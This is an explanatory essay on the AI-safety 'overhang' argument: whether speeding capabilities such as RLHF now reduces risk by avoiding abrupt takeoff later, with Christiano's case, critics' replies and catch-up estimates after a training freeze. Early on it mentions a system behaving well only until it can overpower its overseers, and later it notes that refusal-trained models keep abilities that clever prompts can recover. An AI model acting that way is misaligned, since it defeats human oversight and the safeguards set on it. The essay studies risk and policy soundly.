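# Does advancing AI capabilities early reduce risk? The overhang argument and its critics

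## The argument and the background it needs

In AI safety, the overhang argument is the claim that speeding up AI development does less harm than it seems to, and perhaps some good, because progress held back now tends to arrive later in a rush. An overhang is existing but unused potential for more capable AI, such as idle chips or abilities of a current model that its users have not found. On this view, early progress uses up the overhang gradually instead of letting it build up.

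The question arose because some safety research also makes AI more useful. A technique that gets an AI system to do what people want makes the system less likely to misbehave, and also easier to sell. Sales bring investment, which speeds the arrival of the more powerful systems whose dangers the researchers set out to prevent. People with mostly the same worries about AI have disagreed for years about whether such research is worth doing, and they usually argue about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

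### RLHF and its side effect

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of writing and adjust it until it guesses the next word well. At that point it has absorbed a great deal but has no particular tendency to help. Ask it a question and it may continue with five more questions, because some web pages go that way. RLHF changes the tendency, usually in four steps:

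1. People write examples of good answers, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people mark which they prefer.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73%.
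4. The developers train the language model by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model keeps the cost down because people judge only a limited number of comparisons, and the model's scores replace human judgment for the rest.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons. The simplest plans for aligning AI (getting it to act as people intend) have humans judge what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. By his account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgement was too expensive to train on, so they took little interest in the harder problems with this approach. People may be unable to tell good consequences from bad, and a system may behave well only until it can overpower its overseers. Christiano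 did not expect simple RLHF to solve these problems. He wanted it working so that researchers could move on to methods that might, such as having AI systems help the human judges.

The training used in this research programme also helped OpenAI commercially. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 statement of strategy, cites the move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of more "aligned and steerable" models. ChatGPT also brought language models to a mass market.

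Safety research can unintentionally increase general AI capabilities, a side effect that safety researchers call a capabilities externality. The effect can be direct, when a technique makes systems better at dangerous tasks, or indirect, when useful systems earn money that pays for more chips and staff. Christiano thinks RLHF's effect is indirect. He guesses that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days, but critics think the effect was larger and credit RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

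### Timelines and takeoff speed

"Few days" is a statement about timelines, meaning how long it takes until AI reaches a given level. The overhang argument is mostly about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, or through whatever range of ability is dangerous. Takeoff can be fast or slow whether it comes early or late.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on Christiano's debate with the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains Christiano's test for telling a slow takeoff from a fast one. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth far faster than the world economy has ever seen, about 19% a year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff but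 gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

Takeoff speed matters because it affects how people can respond. In a slow takeoff, the danger becomes obvious before it becomes overwhelming, so researchers can test systems slightly weaker than humans and governments have time to react. In a fast takeoff, safety methods must be ready beforehand because there is no time for trial and error.

An invented example shows how an earlier start can lead to a slower takeoff. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year, starting from 1 unit in year 0, and a system's ability depends only on how many units its developers use. AI is roughly human-level at 64 units and far beyond that at 1,024. Developers who use all the available units each year reach 64 in year 6 and 1,024 in year 10. Now suppose they stop in year 3, at 8 units, and start again in year 9. By then 512 units are available,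 64 times what they were using when they stopped. The speed of the takeoff then depends on how fast they can put the idle units to work.

| Developers' behaviour | Pass 64 units | Reach 1,024 units | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all computing power as it arrives | year 6 | year 10 | 4 years |
| Wait until year 9, then absorb the whole backlog within a year | year 9.4 | year 10 | about 7 months |
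| Wait until year 9, then quadruple their use every year | year 10.5 | year 12.5 | 2 years |

If they absorb the backlog within a year, waiting gains nothing, because the most powerful systems arrive on the same date and people have had seven months with human-level AI by then instead of four years. If they can only quadruple their use each year, waiting delays the most powerful systems by two and a half years but shortens takeoff by two years. Reasonable people could want that trade. Both outcomes assume that the stock of computing power grows at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it, which favours the overhang argument. If AI sales pay for the chip factories, an early start makes the stock grow faster and makes every date in the top row earlier.

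A backlog is also only one possible cause of a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky expects one for reasons that have little to do with idle chips. He argues that some inventions either work or don't, as with the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse version that served as a warning. He also argues that a modest biological change between chimpanzees and humans produced language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. Another possible cause is AI that improves AI. According to the summary of the talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, such a burst might come just as dangerous abilities emerge and alignment techniques that used to work stop working. Starting early would not obviously prevent a fast takeoff from either of these causes, and may bring both closer.

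Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee example also bears on the overhang argument. Evolution, he says, was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a large potential for both went unused until evolution reached them by accident. AI companies do select for usefulness. If a trivial change would make a product ten times better, they will make it, so little potential will go unused. If he is right, competition keeps overhangs small, and a large one arises only when people hold back on purpose or do not realise what they have.

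### Christiano's case against avoiding RLHF

Both circumstances appear in the clearest statement of the argument, which Christiano published in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was responding to the criticism that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

He replied first that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and are not trying to accelerate it, so the capability gains they cause by accident should be a small part of the total, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became commercially important. He also disliked the idea of slowing AI by keeping it bad at what people want, and compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them.

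He then made the overhang argument. If researchers avoid RLHF, he wrote, people will keep underestimating what AI can do. That slows progress for a while but leads to "faster and more abrupt change later", when they discover their mistake. Similarly, slowing the growth of training budgets leads to faster growth later, from a lower base. He would much rather see transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) come from training runs that cost $10 billion than from runs that cost $1 billion. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that a company that has found a $1 billion run to be transformative can raise ten times as much fairly easily, while a tenfold increase from $10 billion takes $100 billion.

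Christiano's argument rests on his view that the great majority of effective safety work will happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because only those systems will show the interesting failures. He therefore values time at that stage more than time now. Overall, he expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits of slowing down progress by avoiding RLHF."

Christiano accepts that avoiding RLHF would have slowed AI, and by writing "most" he also accepts that the slowdown would have had some value. His positive case for the research is that it gave people a basis for harder alignment work. He uses the overhang only to argue that the harm from speeding up AI was smaller.

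### The four premises

Stripped of the details of RLHF, the argument needs four claims:

1. Build-up: when people hold AI development back, unused potential accumulates.
2. Release: once the holding back ends, that potential turns into capability quickly, faster than it would otherwise have grown.
3. Practice: gradual progress, with real systems to study and get used to, is safer than sudden progress.
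4. Price: the speed-up that the safety work causes is small, or slower progress later repays part of it.

If the build-up and release claims are both true, delay makes later progress abrupt. The practice claim explains why abrupt progress would be bad. The price claim is needed to compare that harm with the harm of capabilities arriving sooner. Without it, the other three claims show only that delay has a drawback.

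Fast progress can also leave potential unused, which complicates the build-up claim in a way the 2023 debate mostly passed over. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, wrote that a slower pace, however sincere the case for it, would also benefit the leading AI companies strategically by giving them time to reduce overhangs that their own models' progress had caused. Customers lag behind the models in this way. Maya Mikhailov, head of Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers do not use the most advanced models at all (*Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*). Where the overhang consists of abilities that people have not caught up with, slowing the frontier may shrink it.

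The release claim depends most on how events unfold, because a backlog does harm only if someone eventually uses it quickly. The jump in the middle row of the table may not happen if the restriction lasts or ends in stages, and it will not happen if the backlog takes years of engineering to exploit.

OpenAI relies most heavily on the argument that safety is learned through practice. Its 2023 statement calls a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans) better than a sudden one, because people and institutions get time to understand what is happening and to regulate it. OpenAI wants to deploy weaker versions first so that society faces fewer situations with "one shot to get it right", and it reports that its best safety work came from its most capable models. A later post went further. According to The Decoder's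 *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company came to see AGI as a continuous process and wanted to learn safety from hands-on experience with the systems it had at the time. Learning safety through practice is plausible as a general rule of engineering, but it would fail here if the lessons from weak systems stopped applying once systems became dangerous, a possibility raised in the Anthropic talk.

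The claim that safety researchers' work sped AI up only slightly is in tension with the claim that avoiding such work builds up an overhang. Suppose other companies would have developed RLHF within a few months anyway. Then safety researchers who worked on it sped AI up only slightly, but refusing would have created only a few months' backlog, so there was little overhang for them to prevent. Christiano argues both that others would have done the work and that avoiding it creates an important overhang. These claims are compatible, provided that some share of the time lost to the research, whether large or small, is regained later. An advocate cannot plausibly claim that the same work caused a negligible speed-up and prevented an enormous overhang.

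### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and much of the quarrel comes from attacking one while somebody defends another.

Christiano's general claim is the weakest: the speed-up does less harm than it appears to. It requires only that some of the lost time is regained, or that time later is worth more than time now. The speed-up is still a harm that the research has to make up for in some other way, so someone can accept this claim and still think a given project is a mistake. Christiano himself warns against treating progress on RLHF as automatically progress on alignment.

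A stronger conclusion is that the speed-up is good in itself. That requires the time regained later to be worth more than all the time lost. Christiano has come near this conclusion for particular cases. Later in 2023 he tentatively guessed that faster progress on language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, would be net positive, and he roughly estimated how much time would come back. He still strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents to improve safety, and he thought that accelerating AI in general was, by then, harmful on balance.

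The argument's strongest conclusion is that advanced AI should be built as soon as possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to it in a 2023 company statement, copied to a forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that "many of us" think short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination, partly because an early start leaves less of a compute overhang (unused computing power). Altman thanks Christiano, among others, for reviewing drafts, though reviewing a draft does not imply agreement with it. Altman stopped short of "as soon as possible" and foresaw a time when the leading developers should agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models. In September 2026, PYMNTS reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its gains in capability, and Altman endorsed the call within hours.

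Getting from Christiano's conclusion to this one takes both a larger estimate of the same quantity and a forecast that a late takeoff could not be made gradual by means such as a limit on computing power that governments relax in steps. If it could, less overhang would be no reason to prefer an early start, because a late, gradual takeoff would allow just as much time with dangerous systems as an early, gradual one and more time to prepare for them.

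Other arguments for haste do not depend on an overhang. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons from the interests of people alive now, many of whom will die of ordinary causes while waiting for the medicine that such systems might bring. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning points in the same direction as Christiano's claim about RLHF but shares hardly any premises with it, so an objection to the former does not weaken the latter.

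## What counts as an overhang: chips, methods, untapped abilities and public awareness

Unused potential can come from idle chips, untried methods or investors who have not noticed what AI can do. Each kind builds up for different reasons and takes a different length of time to put to use, so anyone who proposes to shrink an overhang has to say which kind they mean.

### Where the term came from

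The term "overhang" first referred to chips. In October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk in Munich about what would follow if software, more than hardware, were holding AI back. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast by several prominent AI researchers that computers will soon match the brain's processing power at low cost, that software with human-level abilities will probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

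Critics usually dispute the claim that cheap hardware leads to good software. Sandberg (2010) took this criticism seriously in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog summary of the talk, noting that computing capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without a matching rise in machine intelligence. Perhaps AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to run one after another, in which case ten thousand people working for a year probably cannot achieve more than a thousand working for ten.

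If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and the system will improve only as fast as they can get more chips. If software is the limit, chips will keep improving for years after they are good enough for human-level AI. When somebody finally writes the program, there will be enough computing power to run a great many copies at once, or one very fast one. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that an early singularity (the point where AI sets off an explosive rise in its own abilities) would start gradually and a late one would be sharp, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one.

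The argument included a policy conclusion from the start. Sandberg wrote that if a late, sharp singularity looked likely, people should try to remove the software limits early or speed up a technology that depends mainly on hardware, such as emulating a human brain on a computer. He thought removing the software limits was presumably very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, but asked who would want to do that.

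In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in the same sense. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then generalized the idea. In his model, an AI system improves at a rate equal to the effort people put into it divided by its resistance to improvement, and an overhang is a resource that makes this resistance low just as the system reaches human level. Besides a hardware overhang, Bostrom described a content overhang, which is material such as the internet that a system could absorb within weeks once it could read well. He also described an algorithm overhang, which consists of improvements that people have already designed, but he thought it less likely than the others.

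The content overhang has not held up well. One participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, asked why a human-level system that reads extremely fast would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Developers did train language models on internet text long before the models approached human level. The same participant similarly doubted the hardware overhang, because if chips are cheap and can partly replace good software, developers should already be using a lot of them.

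*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, makes the point more generally. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of machines at once, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player. A large stock of chips therefore amplifies a jump that has some other cause, but cannot cause one itself. This may not hold if a method doesn't work at all until one last insight completes it, because its predecessors could not have used the chips. That is possible, but it is an assumption about software, and a large stock of chips is not evidence for it.

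A legal restriction could have the same effect as the missing insight. If a government forbids training runs above a certain size, chips can pile up even though everyone knows how to use them. Many people now use "overhang" in this sense, and what the word measures has also changed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* follows Sandberg in defining the term by the chips available to run powerful AI once the software exists. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, especially by training with more computing power.

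The older sense is still in use. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the hope that the smartest AIs will always need nearly all the world's computing hardware to run, so that no single breakthrough can release thousands of them. The page rejects racing as suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment, an objection that would hold even if the hardware overhang were real and large.

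### Six kinds and how to measure them

It helps to divide hardware overhang into chips available for training models and chips available for running them, and to count money separately.

| Kind | What goes unused | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training overhang | Chips that a developer could turn to a bigger training run within months | The computing power it could gather, divided by what its largest run used |
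| Deployment overhang | Chips that could run copies of a finished model | The number of copies those chips could run, divided by the number running now |
| Algorithmic overhang | Better methods that people know, or could easily find, but have not applied at scale | The factor by which those methods would cut the computing power needed for a given score |
| Elicitation overhang | Abilities of an existing model that its present prompts, tools or fine-tuning do not bring out | The best score anyone can get from the model, less its score in ordinary use |
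| Spending overhang | Money that a developer could raise quickly | That sum, divided by the cost of its largest training run |
| Awareness overhang | Abilities that the public, investors and governments do not know AI has | People's guesses about what current systems can do, collected beforehand and set against the results |

Three of these combine in a simple way. Suppose a developer's largest run used one unit of computing power. Let m be the number of units its investors would pay for, h the number that existing chips could supply, and a the saving from methods it has not yet applied. The biggest jump it could make at short notice, measured in the computing power of its old methods, is then

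a × min(m, h).

With money for 20 units, chips for 8 and methods that are three times as efficient, the jump is 24-fold (8 × 3), or about 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Multiplying by the money as well would be wrong because money and chips limit the same thing. In this example, more money would achieve nothing until there were more chips.

The formula gives an upper limit, because a developer may not be able to use a much larger run well. AI Impacts asks whether a leading company that wanted a run of 10^28 operations could carry it out soon without wasting most of the computing power. At one extreme, developers can efficiently turn money into chips and chips into ability. At the other, a run much larger than any before it gains almost nothing from its extra size. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not claim to know where.

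Another of its questions is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computing power. This separates the effect of chips from the effect of methods. The weaker that model would have been, the more of GPT-4's capability came from methods developed after 2018, and the less idle chips would increase capabilities without those methods.

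Algorithmic overhang has the loosest definition, because "easy to find" depends on who is looking. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research, before it reaches effective limits. Forethought equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. Most of that potential improvement is not an overhang, since nobody yet knows the methods. But potential improvement and overhang could become hard to tell apart. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. This deployment overhang would then make methods that are now hard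 to find easy to find.

Some ways of slowing AI don't create an overhang. AI Impacts gives higher chip prices and a slower spread of ideas as clear examples. It seems right about chip prices, because when computing power costs more, developers buy less of it and factories have less reason to make it, so no stock of unused chips builds up. The spread of ideas is less clear. A method that one company keeps secret is known but unused everywhere else, and a leak would let its rivals apply it quickly. Under the definition in the table, secrecy creates an algorithmic overhang for everyone but the owner.

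### Training a model and running it

The training and deployment overhangs can move in opposite directions because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the chips use each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) about once. In training, they do this for every token of an enormous body of text. After each pass they make a second one, which takes roughly twice as much computation, to work out how each parameter should change. Training on T tokens therefore takes about as much computation as generating 3T tokens.

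Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then generate about 30 trillion tokens every 100 days, or 300 billion a day. A copy of the model that writes ten tokens a second without a break produces 864,000 a day, so the training chips alone could run about 350,000 copies at once. A real developer could run fewer, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it and a working copy also has to read, but the number would still be very large.

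A reader of AI Impacts' post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train and takes about 8 to run, so its training chips could run 1,250 copies. The reader also estimated that a model three times the size needs nine times as many GPUs to train, because a bigger model also needs more text, but only three times as many to run. The larger model would then take 90,000 GPUs to train and 24 to run, so its training chips could run 3,750 copies. So when developers put idle chips into bigger training runs, they use up the training overhang but increase the number of copies they could run when training ends.

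Restrictions can also move the training overhang and the deployment overhang in opposite directions. If a cap limits the size of training runs but lets companies sell their existing models, the training overhang grows as factories deliver more chips. The deployment overhang may shrink meanwhile, if customers want enough copies of the permitted models to fill the new chips. A ban on releasing models but not on training them has the reverse effect, because developers keep making bigger models while the chips that could run them for the public go unused.

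AI Impacts notes that under a ban on releasing models but not on training them, developers still learn how to make more powerful models, while society loses most of its chance to get used to them. Developers could keep much of the benefit to safety research by sharing unreleased models with safety researchers. Even so, a person worried about sudden change should prefer a cap on training that is lifted in stages to a ban on release, although both would be called a pause.

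A company that uses its chips to answer customers' questions can switch them to training if it expects to gain more than it loses in sales. The table therefore counts chips that a developer could divert, and that number depends on contracts and profits as well as on how many chips exist. Counting only idle chips would understate the training overhang, perhaps badly.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and the software around a model

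The line between an untapped ability and a new one is hard to draw. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks a language model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering, and large models then solve many problems that they otherwise get wrong. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so by the definition in the table, the models already had the ability and the prompt closed an elicitation overhang. But writing out the steps also takes many more tokens per answer. Some of the improvement therefore comes from extra computing power at the time of use, which means that chain-of-thought prompting also partly uses up a deployment overhang.

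Conjecture, an AI safety company, used this example against Christiano in 2023. By its account, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then trained their models to reason this way, which made them considerably more capable. Conjecture concluded that this obscurity had drastically slowed AI, and that closing such a gap early speeds AI up.

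Christiano disagreed with nearly every part of this. He thought the technique had become popular about when models became good enough to benefit from it, around the time of PaLM, a large Google model. He considered it the obvious thing to try on mathematics problems and said people inside the AI companies had discussed it many times. He thought any delay had almost no effect on timelines. He also doubted that training models to reason step by step had helped much, and pointed out that ChatGPT was not trained this way.

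His account of the delay is more plausible. If small models gain little from writing out their steps, they had no hidden ability to solve the harder problems, so the overhang began only when models grew and would have lasted months. But he was too quick to dismiss the training. Developers have since made large gains by training models to reason at length before they answer, not just by improving the prompt. Chain-of-thought was therefore an elicitation overhang in the models that responded to the prompt and an algorithmic overhang for later models. Nobody could have measured the algorithmic part in 2022 by testing the models that existed.

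Suppose a testing organisation gives one model the same puzzles twice, with a different harness each time. A harness is the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its moves. The model solves 60% of the puzzles with the plain harness that the organisation uses for every company's models. It solves 97% with a harness that the model's developer built to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

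The model is the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference comes from the software around it. The scores alone cannot show whether the model had the ability all along and the plainer software failed to bring it out, or whether the developer's software did part of the work. In the second case, the higher score reflects both the model and the software. Testing the developer's software on other companies' models would help, since a similar gain for all of them would suggest that it supplies something models generally lack.

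For the overhang argument, the answer matters less than the time and money it takes to get from one score to the other. Anyone who runs the model in a plain setup could gain most of the 37 points by switching to software that already exists, so this overhang could be released about as quickly as any could. A regulator who wants to know what the model could suddenly do should look at the higher score, because the plain result underestimates the model by a wide margin. Even the higher score might turn out to be too low if harnesses improve. A measured elicitation overhang is always a minimum, because testers can only report the best method that anyone has tried.

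### Is closing an overhang just discovering a capability?

Conjecture used the chain-of-thought example to make a general objection. It argued that there is no clear difference between closing a capability overhang and discovering a new capability, so people who close overhangs are simply advancing AI. An ability that somebody finds in today's model also goes into the next model sooner. Conjecture added that nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which models, and that something harmless in GPT-3 may not be harmless in GPT-4.

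One commenter replied that this was what Christiano was saying. He had claimed that discovering capabilities has a good effect, the removal of overhangs, as well as a bad one, so pointing out that both come from the same act does not refute him. Another participant then imagined a world in which closing an overhang is the only step left before AGI, where closing it sooner would plainly be bad. The reply was that nobody in the debate thought advancing capabilities was always good, only that it had a benefit to weigh against the harm.

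The reply is right about Christiano, who accepted that faster progress has a downside. Conjecture's objection does apply to researchers who say that a project merely reveals what a model can already do and so doesn't speed up AI progress. Chain-of-thought prompting shows that revealing an ability can still speed up progress, because developers who saw the ability trained their next models to use it.

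The objection also shows that some overhangs are hard to measure in advance. People can count chips and money before using them, but they usually learn the size of an overhang in hidden abilities or unused methods only when they close it. An advocate can afterwards describe almost any discovery that took few resources as an overhang. Anyone who argues for finding such abilities early needs some reason, beyond the definition of an overhang, to think that others would find them soon anyway, and more abruptly.

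### Which overhangs RLHF can close

RLHF acts most directly on elicitation. It lets users draw on a model's knowledge by simply asking, when they might otherwise need a carefully built prompt. It takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training, which suggests that it mostly brings out existing abilities and adds few new ones. RLHF can also create an elicitation overhang. A model trained to refuse certain requests usually keeps the ability to fulfill them, and a clever prompt or further training may recover it.

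It also raises public awareness almost as directly. People who would never have written a careful prompt can see what a model does when it answers plain questions. Christiano's warning that people would keep underestimating AI was about this awareness overhang, and he said little about unused hardware.

Investors who see the abilities may then pay for larger training runs, so RLHF also indirectly reduces the spending overhang. His warning about training budgets applies here, since a developer whose investors have already paid for the largest run they can afford has no money left for a sudden jump. The drawback is that the larger run happens sooner.

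Developing RLHF reduced the algorithmic overhang by only one method, RLHF itself, and left other unused methods in place. Christiano thought that failing to think of RLHF was a particularly bad reason for AI to be slow, because the idea is fairly obvious and needs no long preparation, so people would quickly make up the lost progress.

RLHF's effect on chips is small and may go either way. The training itself uses few of them. A popular product uses many more to answer customers, which reduces the deployment overhang, but its revenue also pays for new chips, which companies can later divert to training. Shulman and Sandberg's reason for wanting AI early, that chips would otherwise outrun the software, therefore gives RLHF very little support, and the same goes for the compute overhang Altman had in mind. People who doubt that chips are piling up can still accept Christiano's case if they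 believe the public and investors would otherwise have learned of AI's abilities late and all at once.

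## If AI development stops, does it catch up afterwards?

Suppose a government bans developers from training larger AI models for two years. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts compares two simple models of what would happen after the ban ends. In the catch-up model, the ability of the best systems depends only on the date, so developers soon return to the point they would have reached without the ban. In the resumption model, progress restarts from where it stopped, at its old rate, so every later system arrives two years late. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between the two.

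A leading company that pauses alone gets its lead back if it can catch up afterwards, but if it can only resume, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. Opponents of such a pause therefore cannot rely fully on both of the usual warnings, that the company would fall behind for good and that it would build up a dangerous overhang.

Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up and either the limit ends suddenly or they find a way round it, so catching up alone is not enough to make an overhang harmful.

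### How large a jump could idle chips allow?

Let g be the factor by which the computing power of the largest training runs normally grows each year. Let h be the yearly growth factor of the computing power that a developer could put into one run. The government freezes the size of runs for T years while chips keep arriving. A developer that used all it could before the freeze can then make its next run h^T times as large. Normal growth multiplies the size of runs by g^n in n years, so the jump is worth n years of normal growth when g^n = h^T, which gives

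n = T × ln h / ln g.

With h = 2.5, g = 5 and T = 2, the jump is 6.25-fold and n is about 1.1 years. The developers therefore regain at most 1.1 of the two years and stay at least ten months behind. Chips alone could let them catch up fully only if h were as large as g.

Those values of g and h are close to current estimates. *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the training runs of leading language models have grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Across that interval, the 1.1 years would range from 1.0 to 1.3.

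The right value of h is harder to choose. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, but the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At the low end, a developer might have only as much money for its first run after the freeze as for its last run before it. The computing power of its runs would then have grown only as much as performance per dollar, which has risen 49% a year since 2023.

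| What grows during a two-year freeze | h | Jump | Normal growth it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fixed budget buys | 1.49 | 2.2-fold | 0.5 years |
| Computing power at the rate of chip sales | 2.5 | 6.25-fold | 1.1 years |
| Computing power at the rate of the world's stock | 3.3 | 11-fold | 1.5 years |
| Computing power at OpenAI's recent rate | 4 | 16-fold | 1.7 years |

The top row matters because a freeze could reduce the demand for chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) splits the growth of the leading machines, about 2.5-fold a year, into a 1.6-fold increase in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold increase in the performance of each. Chips might keep improving for a while whatever happens to AI, but growth in their number depends on buyers. A short freeze would probably not change orders much, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and much of what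 would open during a two-year freeze would already be under construction when it started.

The formula may overstate how far AI would catch up after a freeze, because it leaves out practice. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the same people have done one of 10^27 a year earlier. He also notes that AI progress speeds up further progress by earning revenue, attracting investors and researchers, producing user data and supplying research tools. A freeze interrupts these effects, but it may also delay the backlash that a frightening new ability could cause, so the formula isn't a strict upper limit.

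However, the formula holds the developer's share of the world's chips constant. A company that could suddenly double its share, by renting chips or moving them from other work, would make a 12.5-fold jump and regain about 1.6 of the two years. Companies have room to expand their share because much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading companies.

Catch-up may become more complete as growth slows. Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because developers have made runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects that to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and longer ones no longer make economic sense. If nothing replaces it, g, the yearly growth factor of training compute, falls from 5 to about 3.6, and developers recover 1.4 years of growth after a two-year freeze instead of 1.1. The jump after the freeze is still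 6.25-fold, but it makes up for more of the missed growth because that growth would have been slower.

### Do methods improve while runs stay small?

Better methods let a developer get more out of the same chips. Suppose, for illustration, that they normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. With training runs also growing fivefold a year, normal progress is equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in computing power. How much of the lost progress developers recover after a two-year freeze on the size of runs depends on whether methods need larger runs to improve.

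| Methods during the freeze | Gain during the freeze | Jump at the end | Time regained in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep improving threefold a year | 9-fold | 6.25-fold | 1.5 years |
| Bring gains only as runs get larger | none | about 22-fold | 1.1 years |
| Stop improving, and larger runs add nothing | none | 6.25-fold | 0.7 years |

The 22-fold jump multiplies the 6.25-fold increase in run size by the 3.5-fold gain from methods that would normally accompany a run of that size. If methods depend on scale, a freeze slows AI more, and progress resumes more abruptly when it ends. If methods improve independently of scale, developers apply them under the ceiling as they find them, and people see much of the progress gradually.

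In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power researchers needed to develop 36 improvements to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. All 36 were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Half would have been possible under very strict limits, such as a cap at the computing power used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow the improvement of methods dramatically.

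A freeze on the largest runs would leave researchers far more computing power than those caps, so this is fairly strong evidence that some progress would continue. But half of the improvements may not bring half of the benefit. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some advances work at any scale, but the ones with the most impact tend to depend on computing power. Barnett also found that the requirements of the more compute-intensive improvements double each year, so a fixed limit would block more of them over time.

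*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points more strongly towards scale. Researchers usually measure how methods improve over time, but computing power has grown so steadily that what looks like an effect of time may be an effect of computing power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a hypothetical example. One innovation might cut the computation needed by a factor of two in a model with 10^5 parameters and by a factor of ten in a model with 10^15. As models grow, the measured saving would rise every year even without new ideas. The measured rate also depends on which old method researchers compare with, and may look unlimited against one and zero against another. The threefold rate in the example is therefore much less reliable than the figures for chips.

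Together, these studies suggest a mix of the table's top two rows. Small experiments would keep producing improvements during a freeze, and some known methods would show their full value only in the first large run after it.

Developers match old results quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. One possible reason, given in the *GATE* paper, is that methods may cut the cost of existing AI abilities faster than they extend the frontier.

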